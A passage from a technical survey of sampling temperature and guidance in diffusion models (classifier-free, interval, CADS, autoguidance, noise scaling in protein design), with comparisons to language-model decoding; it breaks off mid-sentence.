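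In information theory, the typical set is the set of samples whose log density is close to the average. *StressDream* (2026), a paper on video models, adds that a typical sample's other statistics must also be close to their expected values. For example, a picture that is half flat grey and half extra-strong static could have an average log density and still look wrong.

Similarly, among photographs, a smooth green surface may have a higher probability density than any particular picture of a lawn, but the blades can be arranged in so many ways that nearly every sample shows grass. Cooling gives more weight to the density of each possibility and less to the number of possibilities. At β = 4 the static has half its normal contrast, and it fades to grey as β grows.

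### Density and detail among ordinary images

Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2025), in *Devil is in the Details*, developed a way to choose a sample's density without leaving the ordinary range. Their method, density guidance, uses the deterministic sampler and multiplies the score at each step by

η = 1 + √(2D) · Φ⁻¹(q) / ‖σ_t ∇ₓ log p_t(x)‖².

D is the number of values in the sample, and q is the target percentile, so setting q = 0.99 targets a sample with a higher probability density than 99 per cent of ordinary samples. Φ⁻¹ converts the percentile into standard deviations, giving 0 for q = 0.5 and 2.33 for q = 0.99. The method needs no extra runs of the network, because the sampler already computes the score.

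A higher q gave smoother, less detailed pictures with much the same composition. Rescaling the starting noise, as Song and colleagues had done with faces, had almost the same effect. Density guidance therefore controls detail, but users mostly want a temperature to control variety. Karczewski and colleagues could also vary the composition by adding noise only in directions that leave the density unchanged.

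The multipliers are close to 1. While the noise is strong, the denominator is roughly D, so for 49,152 values, reaching even the 99th percentile takes a multiplier of only about 1.015. Dhariwal and Nichol's mildest setting, which made their images blurry, corresponds to a multiplier of 1.02. In a deterministic sampler, that would push samples past the 99.9th percentile.

An exact temperature would be even more sensitive. If the log densities of ordinary samples follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, tempering raises their average by (β − 1)s². In one of the CIFAR-10 models in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, s was 0.42 bits per value, or about 890 nats (units of the natural logarithm) for a whole picture. Setting β to 1.001 would raise the average by about one standard deviation. For the faces, a β of 1.00002 would be enough. The bell curve is no longer a good approximation at β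 = 2, but the samples would leave the range of ordinary pictures at a much smaller β.

Most of this variation in density comes from fine detail. *On the Separability of Information in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that much of the information a diffusion model captures is about microscopic detail. The class of a CIFAR-10 picture, one of ten, can account for at most 2.3 nats. Exact temperature scaling over pixels would therefore mainly affect texture. It would also change which objects appear, since pictures of some classes have higher density than others. For example, Karczewski and colleagues found clearly different densities for pictures of foxes and whistles.

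### The most probable text

Language models have a similar problem. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019), which introduced top-p, used several methods to generate continuations of 5,000 web passages with GPT-2 Large. One was beam search, which looks for a highly probable text by extending several candidates at once. The table compares the results with human text. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to the model. A perplexity of 12 means that the model's uncertainty about each token was, on average, the same as for a choice among 12 equally likely tokens. A text counts as ending in a loop if its last phrase occurs at least three times in a row.

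| Text | Perplexity | Ending in a loop (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.38 | 0.28 |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66 |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 1.48 | 28.94 |
| Sampling at T = 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66 |
| Sampling at T = 1 | 22.73 | 0.22 |

The most probable texts were therefore much more predictable than human writing, and often repetitive. With 64 or more candidates, beam search tended to end the text immediately, much as the image sampler produced blank pictures. The model gave human text a much lower probability per token than it gave these outputs, so better search would not have helped. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that people avoid stating the obvious, so good writing is rarely the most predictable.

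Ordinary sampling almost never produces the most probable text. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which the most probable word has a probability of 0.45. If that held at every step, about one sample in 8.6 million would match the greedy text for twenty words.

Loops also result partly from flaws in the models. Holtzman and colleagues found that each repetition of a phrase makes another more probable. In *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019), 62 per cent of a model's next-token predictions had already occurred in the previous 128 words, compared with 49 per cent of the tokens in real text. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) traces much of the problem to repetition in the training data. These experiments used older models, but *DharmaOCR* (2026) still treats such loops as a problem in small models that transcribe documents.

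Mild cooling helped, however. At T = 0.9, the perplexity of the generated text was closer to that of human text than at T = 1, and a score that combines human judgements with the model's probabilities rose from 0.67 to 0.79. Temperature applied token by token has a wide useful range, whereas according to the calculation for CIFAR-10, an exact temperature over pixels has almost none.

### Density depends on the coordinates

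A more basic objection to tempering continuous data is that the result depends on how the data are represented. Let X be a standard normal variable and Y = exp(X). X might be the logarithm of a brightness and Y the brightness itself, so the two contain the same information.

Tempering X at β = 4 gives a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/4. Its median is 0, so the median of Y stays at exp(0) = 1.

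Tempering Y directly gives a different answer. The density of Y at y is p_X(ln y)/y, where the division by y accounts for the way the exponential spreads out large values. The fourth power of this density is p_X(ln y)⁴/y⁴. Converting back to x means substituting y = exp(x) and multiplying by dy/dx = exp(x), which gives a density proportional to

exp(−2x²) · exp(−4x) · exp(x) = exp(−2x² − 3x).

This is a normal distribution with variance 1/4 and mean −0.75, so the median of Y is now exp(−0.75), or about 0.47. The same temperature leaves the median brightness unchanged in one description and roughly halves it in the other.

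Le Lan and Dinh (2020) show in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that almost any continuous distribution has coordinates in which its density is the same everywhere, so tempering in those coordinates has no effect. They mainly question the use of low density to detect unusual data, but they write that their results also call temperature sampling into question. Multiplying every value by the same constant doesn't change the effect of tempering, because it changes all densities by the same factor. Glow's additive layers allowed an exact temperature for the same reason.

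Tokens do not have this problem, because renumbering the vocabulary leaves every token's probability unchanged and tempering gives the same result. As Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge, though, the choice of tokens is arbitrary. Splitting or merging tokens can change the result of tempering. Suppose the next word is "grey" or "gray" with probability 0.3 each, or "blue" with probability 0.4. At β = 2, the combined chance of the two spellings of grey falls from 60 to 53 per cent. If the vocabulary had one token for both spellings, the chance would rise to 69 per cent.

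### What this means for latent models

Many image models, including Stable Diffusion, generate a compressed version of the picture, called a latent, which a separate network decodes into pixels. The decoder stretches some regions of the latent space more than others, so tempering the latents is not the same as tempering the pictures. Two models could produce the same distribution of pictures at T = 1 but different ones at T = 0.5 because their decoders differ. A temperature measured in one latent space therefore can't be applied to another.

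Temperature might work better in a latent space than on pixels, because compression removes some of the fine detail that dominates the density of pixels, but existing latent spaces keep too much of that detail. The high-density sampler also produced cartoons and blurred pictures with Stable Diffusion 2.1. In EDM2, a latent model of ImageNet photographs, the correlation between low density and large PNG files reached 0.84. Unlike the correlation of 0.97 for faces, this figure did not rely on deliberately blurred pictures.

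### When the most probable answer is the one to want

The case against high density is much weaker when a task has one right answer. Suppose a model estimates the distance to each point in a photograph, and its uncertainty about each distance is a Gaussian with variance v. If the model is well calibrated, the true distance is like another draw from that Gaussian. A sample tempered at inverse temperature β has an expected squared error of

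v + v/β.

The expected error is 2v at β = 1 and 1.25v at β = 4, and approaches v as β grows. The depth map with the highest probability density is smoother than a typical one but has the smallest expected error. Xu and colleagues found that sharpening improves depth maps, whereas slight flattening improves images.

The calculation assumes a single mode. If a blurred object might be near or far, the most probable distance can be badly wrong, and the average of the two distances is certain to be badly wrong. Holtzman and colleagues note a similar limit in translation and summarisation, where the input largely determines the output. Beam search works well for such tasks, but translations can get worse when the search is too thorough. Low temperatures are usually safe for questions with a checkable answer. In La Rosa's test, for example, Llama-3.1-8B scored higher with greedy decoding than with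 sampling at T = 0.7.

The dependence on coordinates also disappears if the problem fixes the coordinates. In a physical system at equilibrium, the density over the positions of the particles is proportional to exp(−E/kT), where E is the energy, k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the physical temperature. Raising that density to a power gives exactly the distribution at another temperature. Describing a molecule by its bond angles instead adds a volume factor to the density. This factor does not depend on temperature, so it must not be raised to the power. As with the 13 particles, the aim is the right distribution, so a low-energy arrangement is no better than any other sample.

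## Guidance, the control used in practice

Exact tempering over pixels would mainly change texture, but most users of image models care more about whether the picture matches their prompt. Guidance strengthens that match. The user supplies a condition c, such as a class label or a text prompt, and a guidance scale, which sets how strongly the sampler favours images that fit c. All large image generators rely heavily on guidance, as Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues (2024) note in *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality*.

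### Classifier guidance

Bayes' rule splits the probability of an image under a condition into two factors:

p(x | c) ∝ p(x) · p(c | x).

Here p(x) is the probability of the image without any prompt, and p(c | x) is the probability that the condition applies to the image, which is what a classifier estimates. Taking the logarithm and then the gradient turns the product into a sum. Classifier guidance, which Dhariwal and Nichol popularised in 2021, multiplies the classifier's part of that sum by the guidance scale β:

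∇ log p(x) + β ∇ log p(c | x).

At every step, the program runs the diffusion network to get the score. It also runs the classifier on the noisy image and computes how to change each pixel to make the condition more probable. It multiplies this direction by β, adds it to the score and takes an ordinary denoising step in the combined direction.

At β = 0 the sampler ignores the condition, at β = 1 it follows the ordinary conditional distribution, and above 1 it gives the condition extra weight. Papers number this scale differently. Ho and Salimans use w = 0 for the ordinary conditional model, so their w equals β − 1, and their setting of w = 0.1 is β = 1.1.

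The classifier has to work on very noisy images, so a standard one will not do. Most of what an image contains is also irrelevant to its label, so the classifier's gradient can point in almost any direction, as Dieleman explains in *Guidance*. At a high scale, the sampler may produce images that the classifier assigns to the right class but that don't look like it. In *The geometry of diffusion guidance*, Dieleman (2023) describes a way to use a standard classifier by applying it to the diffusion model's current prediction of the clean image, which is blurry but not noisy. The program must then compute gradients through the diffusion network as well as the classifier.

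### Classifier-free guidance

Ho and Salimans removed the classifier by training one network to predict noise both with and without a condition. They replaced the condition with an empty marker in a random share of the training examples. Shares of 10 and 20 per cent worked about equally well, and 50 per cent was consistently worse.

Bayes' rule then supplies the classifier's gradient as a difference between two scores:

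∇ log p(c | x) = ∇ log p(x | c) − ∇ log p(x).

Each sampling step now has four parts:

1. Run the network on the noisy image with the condition.
2. Run it on the same image with the empty marker.
3. Compute: unconditional prediction + β × (conditional prediction − unconditional prediction).
4. Use the result in an ordinary denoising step.

Suppose the brightness of a pixel runs from 0 to 1, and the network predicts a final value of 0.5 without the prompt and 0.6 with it. At β = 3 the guided prediction is 0.5 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.8. At β = 8 it is 1.3, which is above the maximum brightness. Such extrapolation is a plausible reason why strongly guided images have harsh, saturated colours.

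Many image programs also accept a negative prompt, a description of what the picture should not contain. The program uses this description in place of the empty marker, so the sampler moves away from the unwanted content. The same formula works for diffusion models of text, and Buzzard applied it to them.

### What the scale sharpens

Undoing the gradient and the logarithm gives the distribution that guidance is said to target:

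p(x) · p(c | x)^β.

The exponent β applies only to p(c | x), the fit between the image and the condition, so it acts as an inverse temperature for that factor and leaves p(x) unchanged. Suppose the model could generate three pictures for the prompt "a dog". The first shows a common breed, and the second shows a rare breed and is a third as probable under p(x). Both are unmistakably dogs, with p(c | x) = 0.9. The third is as probable as the first, but the animal might be a wolf, so p(c | x) = 0.45.

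| Picture | Ordinary conditional model (%) | Stated target of guidance, β = 3 (%) | Tempered distribution, β = 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common breed | 55 | 69 | 86 |
| Rare breed | 18 | 23 | 3 |
| Dog or wolf | 27 | 9 | 11 |

Tempering nearly eliminates the rare breed because it is improbable, whereas the target of guidance keeps the two breeds at three to one and removes the ambiguous picture. Guidance can also introduce a bias, because it favours distinctive images, which are not always typical. Huskies resemble wolves, so strong guidance towards unmistakable dogs would make huskies rarer, however common they are in the data. Ho and Salimans show the same effect with three bell-shaped classes in a plane. As the guidance scale rises, the samples of each class move away from the other two classes and crowd into a small region.

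### The first sweep

Ho and Salimans tested classifier-free guidance on ImageNet photographs of 64 × 64 pixels, with 50,000 samples at each setting. The table gives the results from their 2021 workshop paper, with their scale converted to β.

| β | FID | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no guidance) | 1.80 | 53.7 |
| 1.1 | 1.55 | 66.1 |
| 1.3 | 3.03 | 92.8 |
| 2 | 12.6 | 170.1 |
| 3 | 21.0 | 225.5 |
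| 5 | 26.2 | 260.2 |

A little guidance improved both scores, while more guidance improved one and worsened the other, much as truncation did in BigGAN. The published pictures also show that variety fell and each image became clearer.

Classifier-free guidance runs the network twice per step, which matters in comparisons. On 128 × 128 images, it reached an FID of 2.43 with 256 steps, against 2.97 for Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier-guided model. With 128 steps, the fair comparison for speed, its best FID was 3.02.

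### Where guidance differs from temperature

Guidance requires a condition, such as a prompt or label, because it compares the model's predictions with and without one. It also cannot reproduce the effect of a temperature above 1. Setting β below 1 adds variety by weakening the prompt's influence, so at β = 0 a request for a dog can return a picture of anything. A high temperature would instead return more unusual dogs.

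The samples also do not follow the stated distribution. Moufad, Janati and colleagues (2025) prove this with a Gaussian example in *Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Gibbs-like Guidance*. A version of that example shows how large the error can be. Let x be drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the condition be a measurement of x that equals 1 and has an error variance of 1. The ordinary conditional distribution then has mean 0.5 and variance 0.5. The table compares the stated target with the exact result of the deterministic sampler when it starts from very strong noise.

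| β | Target mean | Guided mean | Target variance | Guided variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 1.11 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 1.20 | 0.11 | 0.004 |

At β = 4 the samples are far too narrow, and their mean lies beyond the measurement, whereas the target's mean never does. The error begins early, while the noise is strong. The noisy value then carries almost no information, so the network predicts the average, which is 0 without the condition and 0.5 with it. The guided prediction is therefore 0 + 4 × 0.5 = 2. The sampler partly corrects this overshoot as the noise falls. The stochastic sampler narrows the samples less, to a variance of 0.14 at β = 4, but they still don't match the target.

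The cause is the one that defeats multiplying the score: sharpening a distribution and then adding noise is not the same as adding noise and then sharpening. Moufad and colleagues derive the missing piece. The correct score is

guided score + (β − 1) ∇R.

R is a Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. It compares the clean images that could lie behind the noisy one when the condition is known with those that could lie behind it when the condition is unknown. Its gradient acts as a repulsive force that keeps samples from crowding together. No one can read R off the network's output, but R's gradient shrinks in proportion to the noise variance, so guidance is nearly correct once little noise remains. (Particle methods, which copy and delete samples along the way, can also correct the error.)

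Without this term, guidance can lose whole modes. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues applied a scale of 6 to a one-dimensional distribution with two modes, and almost no samples reached one of them. They used exact predictions, so network error can't explain the loss. Part of such a shift could be correct, since the stated target gives more probability to modes that fit the condition better. But when Moufad and colleagues ran a similar example, also with the correct score, guidance collapsed onto one mode and neglected regions that still held much of the target's probability.

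### Guiding only at middle noise levels

If the harm occurs at high noise, one remedy is to leave guidance off there. In the Gaussian example, turning on guidance with β = 4 only once the noise variance has fallen to 0.5 gives a mean of 0.70 and a variance of 0.21, close to the target values of 0.80 and 0.20. Applying guidance throughout gives 1.11 and 0.06.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues use the chosen scale only between a lower and an upper noise level, and turn guidance off elsewhere by setting β = 1. In their two-mode example, leaving guidance off above a noise level of 0.6 restored the lost mode. They also tested this on EDM2, the latent model of ImageNet photographs, at 512 × 512 pixels. For the largest version, the best FID with ordinary guidance was 1.81, at a scale of 1.2. Applying guidance in only 6 of the 32 steps lowered it to 1.40, at a scale of 2.0. For the diffusion transformer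 DiT-XL/2, FID fell from 3.04 to 2.40 with guidance in 75 of the 250 steps.

The gain came mostly from variety. Optimising for a variant of FID that uses features from a newer network raised recall and hardly changed precision. The best results on this variant also came with a higher noise range and a guidance scale of 2.9, so the best interval depends on the measure.

The effect of guidance depends on the noise level. At high noise, it pulls the images for a prompt towards a handful of templates. At middle levels, it makes the sampler settle on one set of features, which gives crisp detail. At low levels it does little, so leaving it off saves time with little effect on the image. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues also tried switching guidance on or off at a single step. These tests consistently underestimated the harm from guidance, which suggests that the damage accumulates over several steps.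 Fading guidance in and out smoothly worked no better than switching it abruptly.

They extended the method to Stable Diffusion XL and chose the settings by eye. They used a guidance scale of 16 at noise levels from 0.28 to 5.42, which covered half the steps. The pictures kept the crisp look of strong guidance, but their compositions were more varied and their colours more natural. Sampling was over 20 per cent faster because steps without guidance need only one prediction.

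### Repeated refinement with Gibbs-like guidance

Moufad and colleagues also use the fact that guidance is nearly correct at low noise, but they apply it differently. Their sampler first makes a complete image with little or no guidance, which preserves variety. It then repeatedly adds a moderate amount of noise to the image and removes it with strong guidance. The method is named after Gibbs sampling, a statistical method that also approaches a target through repeated partial updates.

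Adding more noise in each round speeds up convergence but brings back the error of ordinary guidance. In the Gaussian example with β = 4, adding noise of variance 0.1 in each round eventually gives a mean of 0.82 and a variance of 0.18, close to the target, but after two rounds the mean is only 0.62 and the variance is still 0.31. In tests on images, recall fell as the added noise grew.

With a fixed budget of 32 steps, two rounds worked best, because further rounds left too few steps for each. On the largest EDM2 model, Gibbs-like guidance had an FID of 1.48, against 1.50 for interval guidance and 1.81 for ordinary guidance. On the small model, interval guidance was slightly ahead, at 1.71 against 1.78. The two methods are therefore about level on images, and interval guidance is simpler to add to an existing program. Gibbs-like guidance had a clearer lead in generating sound from text,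 where its best distance to real recordings was 1.61, against 1.74 for interval guidance and 1.78 for ordinary guidance.

### Blurring the condition early in sampling

Condition-annealed sampling, or CADS, leaves the guidance formula alone and corrupts the prompt. Image models represent a prompt or label as a vector of numbers, y. Sadat and colleagues replace it at each step with

ŷ = √a · y + s · √(1 − a) · n,

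where n is fresh Gaussian noise and s sets its strength. The number a is 0 at the start of sampling, rises steadily during the middle and stays at 1 to the end. The network therefore sees pure noise instead of the prompt while the composition forms, and the true prompt while the details form. The program then rescales ŷ to the mean and spread of the original vector, which keeps the sampling stable.

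The table shows the effect at a fixed high scale. The ImageNet model is DiT-XL/2 at 256 × 256 pixels.

| Model | Sampler | FID | Precision | Recall | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, β = 5 | Ordinary guidance | 20.83 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 5.07 |
| ImageNet, β = 5 | CADS | 9.47 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 7.98 |
| Stable Diffusion, β = 9 | Ordinary guidance | 49.48 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 4.80 |
| Stable Diffusion, β = 9 | CADS | 44.16 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 6.41 |

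The gain was largest for a model that generates images of a person in a given pose and was trained on only about 10,000 fashion photographs. Without CADS, its images for each pose were almost identical, with a Vendi score of 1.04. CADS raised the score to 2.31.

Comparing results at a fixed high scale overstates the benefit of CADS, because a user who wants variety could lower the scale instead. It is fairer to compare each method at a scale that suits it. Without CADS, at β = 1.5, the ImageNet model had an FID of 2.27, a recall of 0.57, a precision of 0.83 and an Inception Score of 278. With CADS, at β = 2.25, it had an FID of 1.81, a recall of 0.64, a precision of 0.78 and an Inception Score of 288. CADS still does better on all of these measures except precision, but its advantage is much smaller than at a fixed high scale.

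Sadat and colleagues also tried changing the guidance scale on the same schedule without adding noise to the prompt. At β = 5 this improved FID only from 20.83 to 18.42, so the noise seems to matter. The noise strength s has to be chosen carefully. In one series, FID was 19.5 at s = 0.025, 15.8 at 0.1 and 42.6 at 0.25.

### Why guidance improves images at all

If the network's predictions were exact, guidance would only distort the conditional distribution. But samples from real models look much better with guidance, so it must also correct some flaw in the network. In *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues argue that this flaw arises because trained models tend to overestimate how variable the data are. The network therefore also generates samples from sparse regions, where it had too little data to learn what a good image looks like, and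 some of them come out broken.

This affects the unconditional prediction more than the conditional one, because the unconditional prediction must cover every class at once and gets only a small share of the training. Without guidance, the small EDM2 model has an FID of 2.56 with a class label and 11.67 without one. Its unconditional distribution is therefore more spread out, and the ratio of the conditional density to the unconditional one is highest where the real data lie. Guidance moves samples towards a higher ratio, so it pulls them away from the badly learned regions as well as towards the prompt.

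Karras and colleagues separate these two effects with a method they call autoguidance. Both predictions receive the same condition, but one comes from a smaller network with less training:

weak prediction + β × (strong prediction − weak prediction).

The guidance has almost no effect unless the two networks' predictions differ. When they do, the weak network's prediction probably has the same kind of error as the strong network's, but worse, so moving away from the weak prediction reduces the error.

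An experiment with artificial damage supports this explanation. Karras and colleagues randomly disabled 5 per cent of the signals in a good network, which worsened its FID from 2.56 to 4.98. They then guided it with a copy that had 10 per cent disabled and an FID of 15.00. The combination scored 2.55, so guidance undid the damage. Guidance also undid the damage when they instead added different amounts of extra noise to each copy's input. It did not help when one copy had disabled signals and the other had extra noise, so the weak model has to share the strong model's weaknesses.

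The table gives the best FID that Karras and colleagues list for each method on ImageNet at 512 × 512 pixels.

| Method | Small EDM2 | Largest EDM2 |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 2.56 | 1.91 |
| Ordinary guidance | 2.23 | 1.81 |
| Guidance at middle noise levels | 1.68 | 1.40 |
| Guidance with a weaker copy | 1.34 | 1.25 |

Autoguidance needs no condition, so it also works on models without prompts. It lowered the FID of the small unconditional model from 11.67 to 3.86. It also keeps more variety than ordinary guidance because it does not favour distinctive images of a class. In one example, raising the scale of ordinary guidance turned an unusual palace into an idealised one, while autoguidance produced a wider range of compositions.

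Training the weaker network adds little computation, 3.6 per cent for the small model and about 11 per cent for the largest. But a suitable network is hard to get, because the recommended choice is an early snapshot of a smaller model trained on the same data, and developers of large image generators rarely release such snapshots. When Karras and colleagues tested DeepFloyd IF, a large text-to-image system, they had to use a smaller finished version as the guide. This guide improved the images while preserving more of their style and complexity than ordinary guidance did.

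### Getting the weaker prediction from the same network

Entropy rectifying guidance avoids the second network by impairing the main one. Modern image networks rely on attention, in which each part of the image gives a weight to every other part and uses those weights to combine their information. A softmax computes the weights, so attention has its own temperature. In *Entropy Rectifying Guidance for Diffusion and Flow Models*, Berrada Ifriqi, Romero-Soriano and colleagues (2025) change that temperature from the value used in training and use the resulting worse prediction as the weak one. They do the same in the network that reads the prompt, where both sharper and flatter attention worked. Changing the attention temperature serves only to worsen a prediction and does not set the temperature of the samples.

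One comparison of several methods used a text-to-image model with 1.9 billion parameters and about 40,000 captioned photographs. All the methods run the network twice per step. Density measures quality, and higher is better for every measure except FID.

| Method | FID | Recall | Density | VQA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guidance | 12.81 | 44.0 | 98.2 | 70.2 |
| Guidance with a weaker copy | 16.62 | 34.6 | 87.0 | 73.5 |
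| CADS | 11.93 | 45.8 | 101.0 | 73.4 |
| Adaptive projected guidance | 11.88 | 45.2 | 104.1 | 72.5 |
| Entropy rectifying guidance | 13.62 | 41.4 | 120.3 | 74.0 |
| Entropy rectifying with adaptive projected | 11.37 | 50.3 | 115.1 | 73.6 |

Adaptive projected guidance reduces saturation by emphasising the part of the guidance that is perpendicular to the conditional prediction. Berrada Ifriqi and colleagues say their method, entropy rectifying guidance, improves quality, diversity and fit to the prompt together, but by itself it had slightly worse FID and recall than ordinary guidance. CADS and adaptive projected guidance each improved on ordinary guidance in all four columns. Entropy rectifying guidance combined with adaptive projected guidance did too, and had the best FID and recall in the table.

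The weaker copy did poorly in this test, although it led on ImageNet. This copy was an early snapshot of the same size, whereas Karras and colleagues got their best results from one that was also smaller. Size may not be the whole explanation, because they found that reduced training alone still gave an FID of 1.51 on the small EDM2 model, well ahead of ordinary guidance. The ranking of methods on one model may not hold on another.

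Like autoguidance, the method works without a condition. With empty prompts, it lowered the text-to-image model's FID from 101.5 without guidance to 36.3.

### Models with guidance built in

Developers can also train guidance into the network, so that sampling takes one run per step instead of two. In guidance distillation, a new network learns to reproduce the guided prediction of an existing model. If the training covers a range of scales, the new network can take β as an input, and the user can still choose the scale. If it covers only one scale, the user can no longer trade quality for variety through guidance or use interval guidance, which requires changing the scale during sampling. CADS is still possible if the program can alter the prompt's vector.

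A related approach trains a model from the start to work without guidance. *Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance* (2025) illustrates this with two classes of points arranged in a grid. Ordinary guidance removed outliers but crowded the samples into the centre. The new model produced fewer outliers than an unguided model and covered the data better than a guided one. But a grid of points is an easy test, so users should check how varied such a model's pictures are before giving up an adjustable guidance scale.

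### Choosing a scale

A guidance scale that works well for one model may not work well for another. FID was best at β = 1.2 for the largest EDM2 model, 1.4 for the small one and 1.5 for DiT-XL/2, while Sadat and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion at 9. The number also depends on the convention, so it helps to check first whether the program uses 0 or 1 to mean "no guidance".

The guidance scale with the best FID tends to look too low by eye, so a user who wants a few good pictures should choose the scale by looking at images. The simplest test is to generate the same prompts from the same seeds at several scales, starting from no guidance, and to keep the lowest scale at which the images are clear and match the prompt. Each prompt needs several seeds, because the user can't tell from one image whether the others all look like it.

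| What the images show | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Blur, missing detail, or parts of several incompatible pictures | Too little guidance | A higher scale |
| Saturated colours and harsh contrast | Too much guidance, especially at high noise | A lower scale or a lower upper noise limit |
| The same simple composition from every seed | Guidance at high noise | A lower upper noise limit, or CADS |
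| Cluttered composition and bland colours | Guidance that starts too late | A higher upper noise limit |
| Good pictures that ignore the prompt | Too little guidance, or too much noise in CADS | A higher scale or weaker noise |

For interval guidance, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues recommend setting the lower noise limit to zero and finding the upper limit first. The lower limit has little effect on the images, so the user can then raise it to save time until quality begins to suffer. For a first search by FID, 5,000 images are enough, instead of the usual 50,000. The best interval for the small EDM2 model did not change when they halved or doubled the number of sampling steps, so a user can tune the interval with fewer steps and keep it when using more.

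Variety can also come from the prompt. Dieleman points out in *Guidance* that the condition often captures most of the variation that users care about. Someone who wants different dogs can name different breeds, places and times of day, and keep the guidance scale at which each picture looks best.

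## Rescaling the score or the noise during sampling

Standard guidance needs a prompt or a label, but a sampler can also trade off quality and variety without either, by changing the amount of fresh noise it adds at each step, the size of the network's prediction, or the noise level it passes to the network. These changes need no retraining or extra runs of the network. They generally do not produce samples from the tempered distribution, so a user needs to know how much each one narrows the modes and changes the proportion of samples in each mode.

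### Less noise in protein design

Reducing the noise at every step blurred Dhariwal and Nichol's generated photographs, but it is standard practice in protein design, where it is called constant noise scaling. The models used there generate a protein's backbone, the path its chain of amino acids takes through space. A backbone is useful only if some sequence of amino acids folds into it. To check this, one program proposes sequences for the backbone and another predicts how each would fold. The backbone counts as designable if the closest predicted structure is within 2 ångströms (0.2 nanometres) of it.

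Yim, Trippe and colleagues (2023), in *SE(3) diffusion model with application to protein backbone generation*, tested the method on their model FrameDiff with 810 backbones at each setting. With the full noise, 11 per cent were designable. Halving the noise raised this to 23 per cent, and cutting it to a tenth raised it to 28 per cent. Variety, measured as the number of clusters of similar structures divided by the number of samples, fell from 0.75 to 0.56 and then 0.53.

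Larger models gain much more. In *Proteina*, Geffner, Didi and colleagues (2025) sampled a flow-matching model with and without reduced noise. The table gives their results for a model trained on about 590,000 predicted structures. The counts of distinct designable structures are out of 500 backbones. The distance from the training data works like FID but uses features from a network that classifies protein folds. Sheets and helices are the two main local shapes in a protein chain.

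| Sampling | Designable (%) | Distinct designable structures | Distance from training data | Share of sheets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | 19.6 | 91 | 21 | 13.2 |
| Noise scale 0.5 | 91.4 | 323 | 360 | 7.2 |
| Noise scale 0.45 | 96.4 | 305 | 368 | 6.9 |
| Noise scale 0.35 | 98.2 | 239 | 392 | 5.8 |
| Noise scale 0.4, with fold labels | 91.4 | 262 | 128 | 13.7 |

Reducing the noise makes the designable structures more alike, but it produces so many more of them that the number of distinct ones more than triples. That number is highest at a noise scale of 0.5, so a designer who wants many different candidates would do better with that setting than with the one that gives the highest designability.

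The drawback is a large departure from the training data. By this distance measure, two random halves of a database of natural proteins are about 10 apart, and two sets with no fold architecture in common are 452 apart. The share of sheets also falls by about half. Geffner and colleagues counted sheets only in designable backbones, so the designability test alone does not explain the fall.

In *Illuminating protein space with a programmable generative model*, Ingraham, Baranov and colleagues (2023) reported a similar shift in their model Chroma, which has its own low-temperature sampler. Chroma produced too many helices, apparently because low-temperature sampling exaggerated the bias toward helices in natural proteins.

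Constant noise scaling shifts the shares because, as in the mixtures of Gaussians, it keeps samples too close to the average of the data while the modes are still merged. A possible remedy, shown in the last row of the table, is to give the model fold labels in the proportions found in its training data. When Geffner and colleagues did this, it restored the share of sheets and brought the samples much closer to the training data, and 91 per cent of the samples were still designable.

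### Choosing a noise scale

Noise scales from different programs are not directly comparable. FrameDiff's scale multiplies the standard deviation of the noise, and Proteina's multiplies the variance. A setting of 0.5 therefore leaves a quarter of the noise variance in FrameDiff and half of it in Proteina.

Good values tend to lie in the middle of the range. *Generating Novel, Designable, and Diverse Protein Structures* (2023) found the best balance at 0.4 for the Genie model. In *Variable-Length Generative Protein Design via Generalized Poisson Flow* (2026), raising the scale from 0.35 to 0.5 lowered designability from 96.1 to 82.6 per cent and raised diversity from 0.26 to 0.45. Lowering the scale from 0.35 to 0.3 raised designability by only 1.6 points.

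The best noise scale also depends on the number of steps. *SPID* (2025) trained fast generators to imitate slower ones and found that designability peaked at a noise scale of about 0.45 with 10 steps and 0.3 with 16. Very low noise reduced designability without restoring diversity. Some models use separate noise scales for different parts of the protein. *Consistent Synthetic Sequences Unlock Structural Diversity* (2025) uses one for the side chains and another for the backbone, which it sets to about 0.6 for diversity in its shorter proteins and to 0.2 or 0.3 for designability.

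It is unclear why this method helps protein generation so much when it spoils images. Lin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Ultra-Capable Protein Design*, suggest that many natural proteins are too flexible for current programs to predict their structures from a single sequence, and that low noise favours rigid proteins. If so, part of the gain comes from generating proteins whose structures are easier to predict, and the extra backbones that pass the test may not all be better proteins.

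Lin and colleagues also point out that reducing the noise means the network receives structures that are less noisy than those it was trained on at the same step. Their own model, Genie 3, keeps the fresh noise at full strength. At each step it estimates the clean structure, adds back part of the predicted noise, multiplied by a "direction scale", and then adds fresh noise. A direction scale below 1 still leaves less noise than the schedule specifies, so this method does not fully remove the mismatch.

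### Temporal Score Rescaling

Xu and colleagues wanted to narrow or widen the modes without changing their shares. If the data are a mixture of Gaussians with weights w_m, means μ_m and covariances Σ_m, their target is

Σ_m w_m N(μ_m, Σ_m / k).

At k below 1, the modes widen. At k = 4, each mode has half its original standard deviation but the same share of the samples, so k is not an inverse temperature for the whole distribution.

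Their method, Temporal Score Rescaling, multiplies the network's score or noise prediction at each step by

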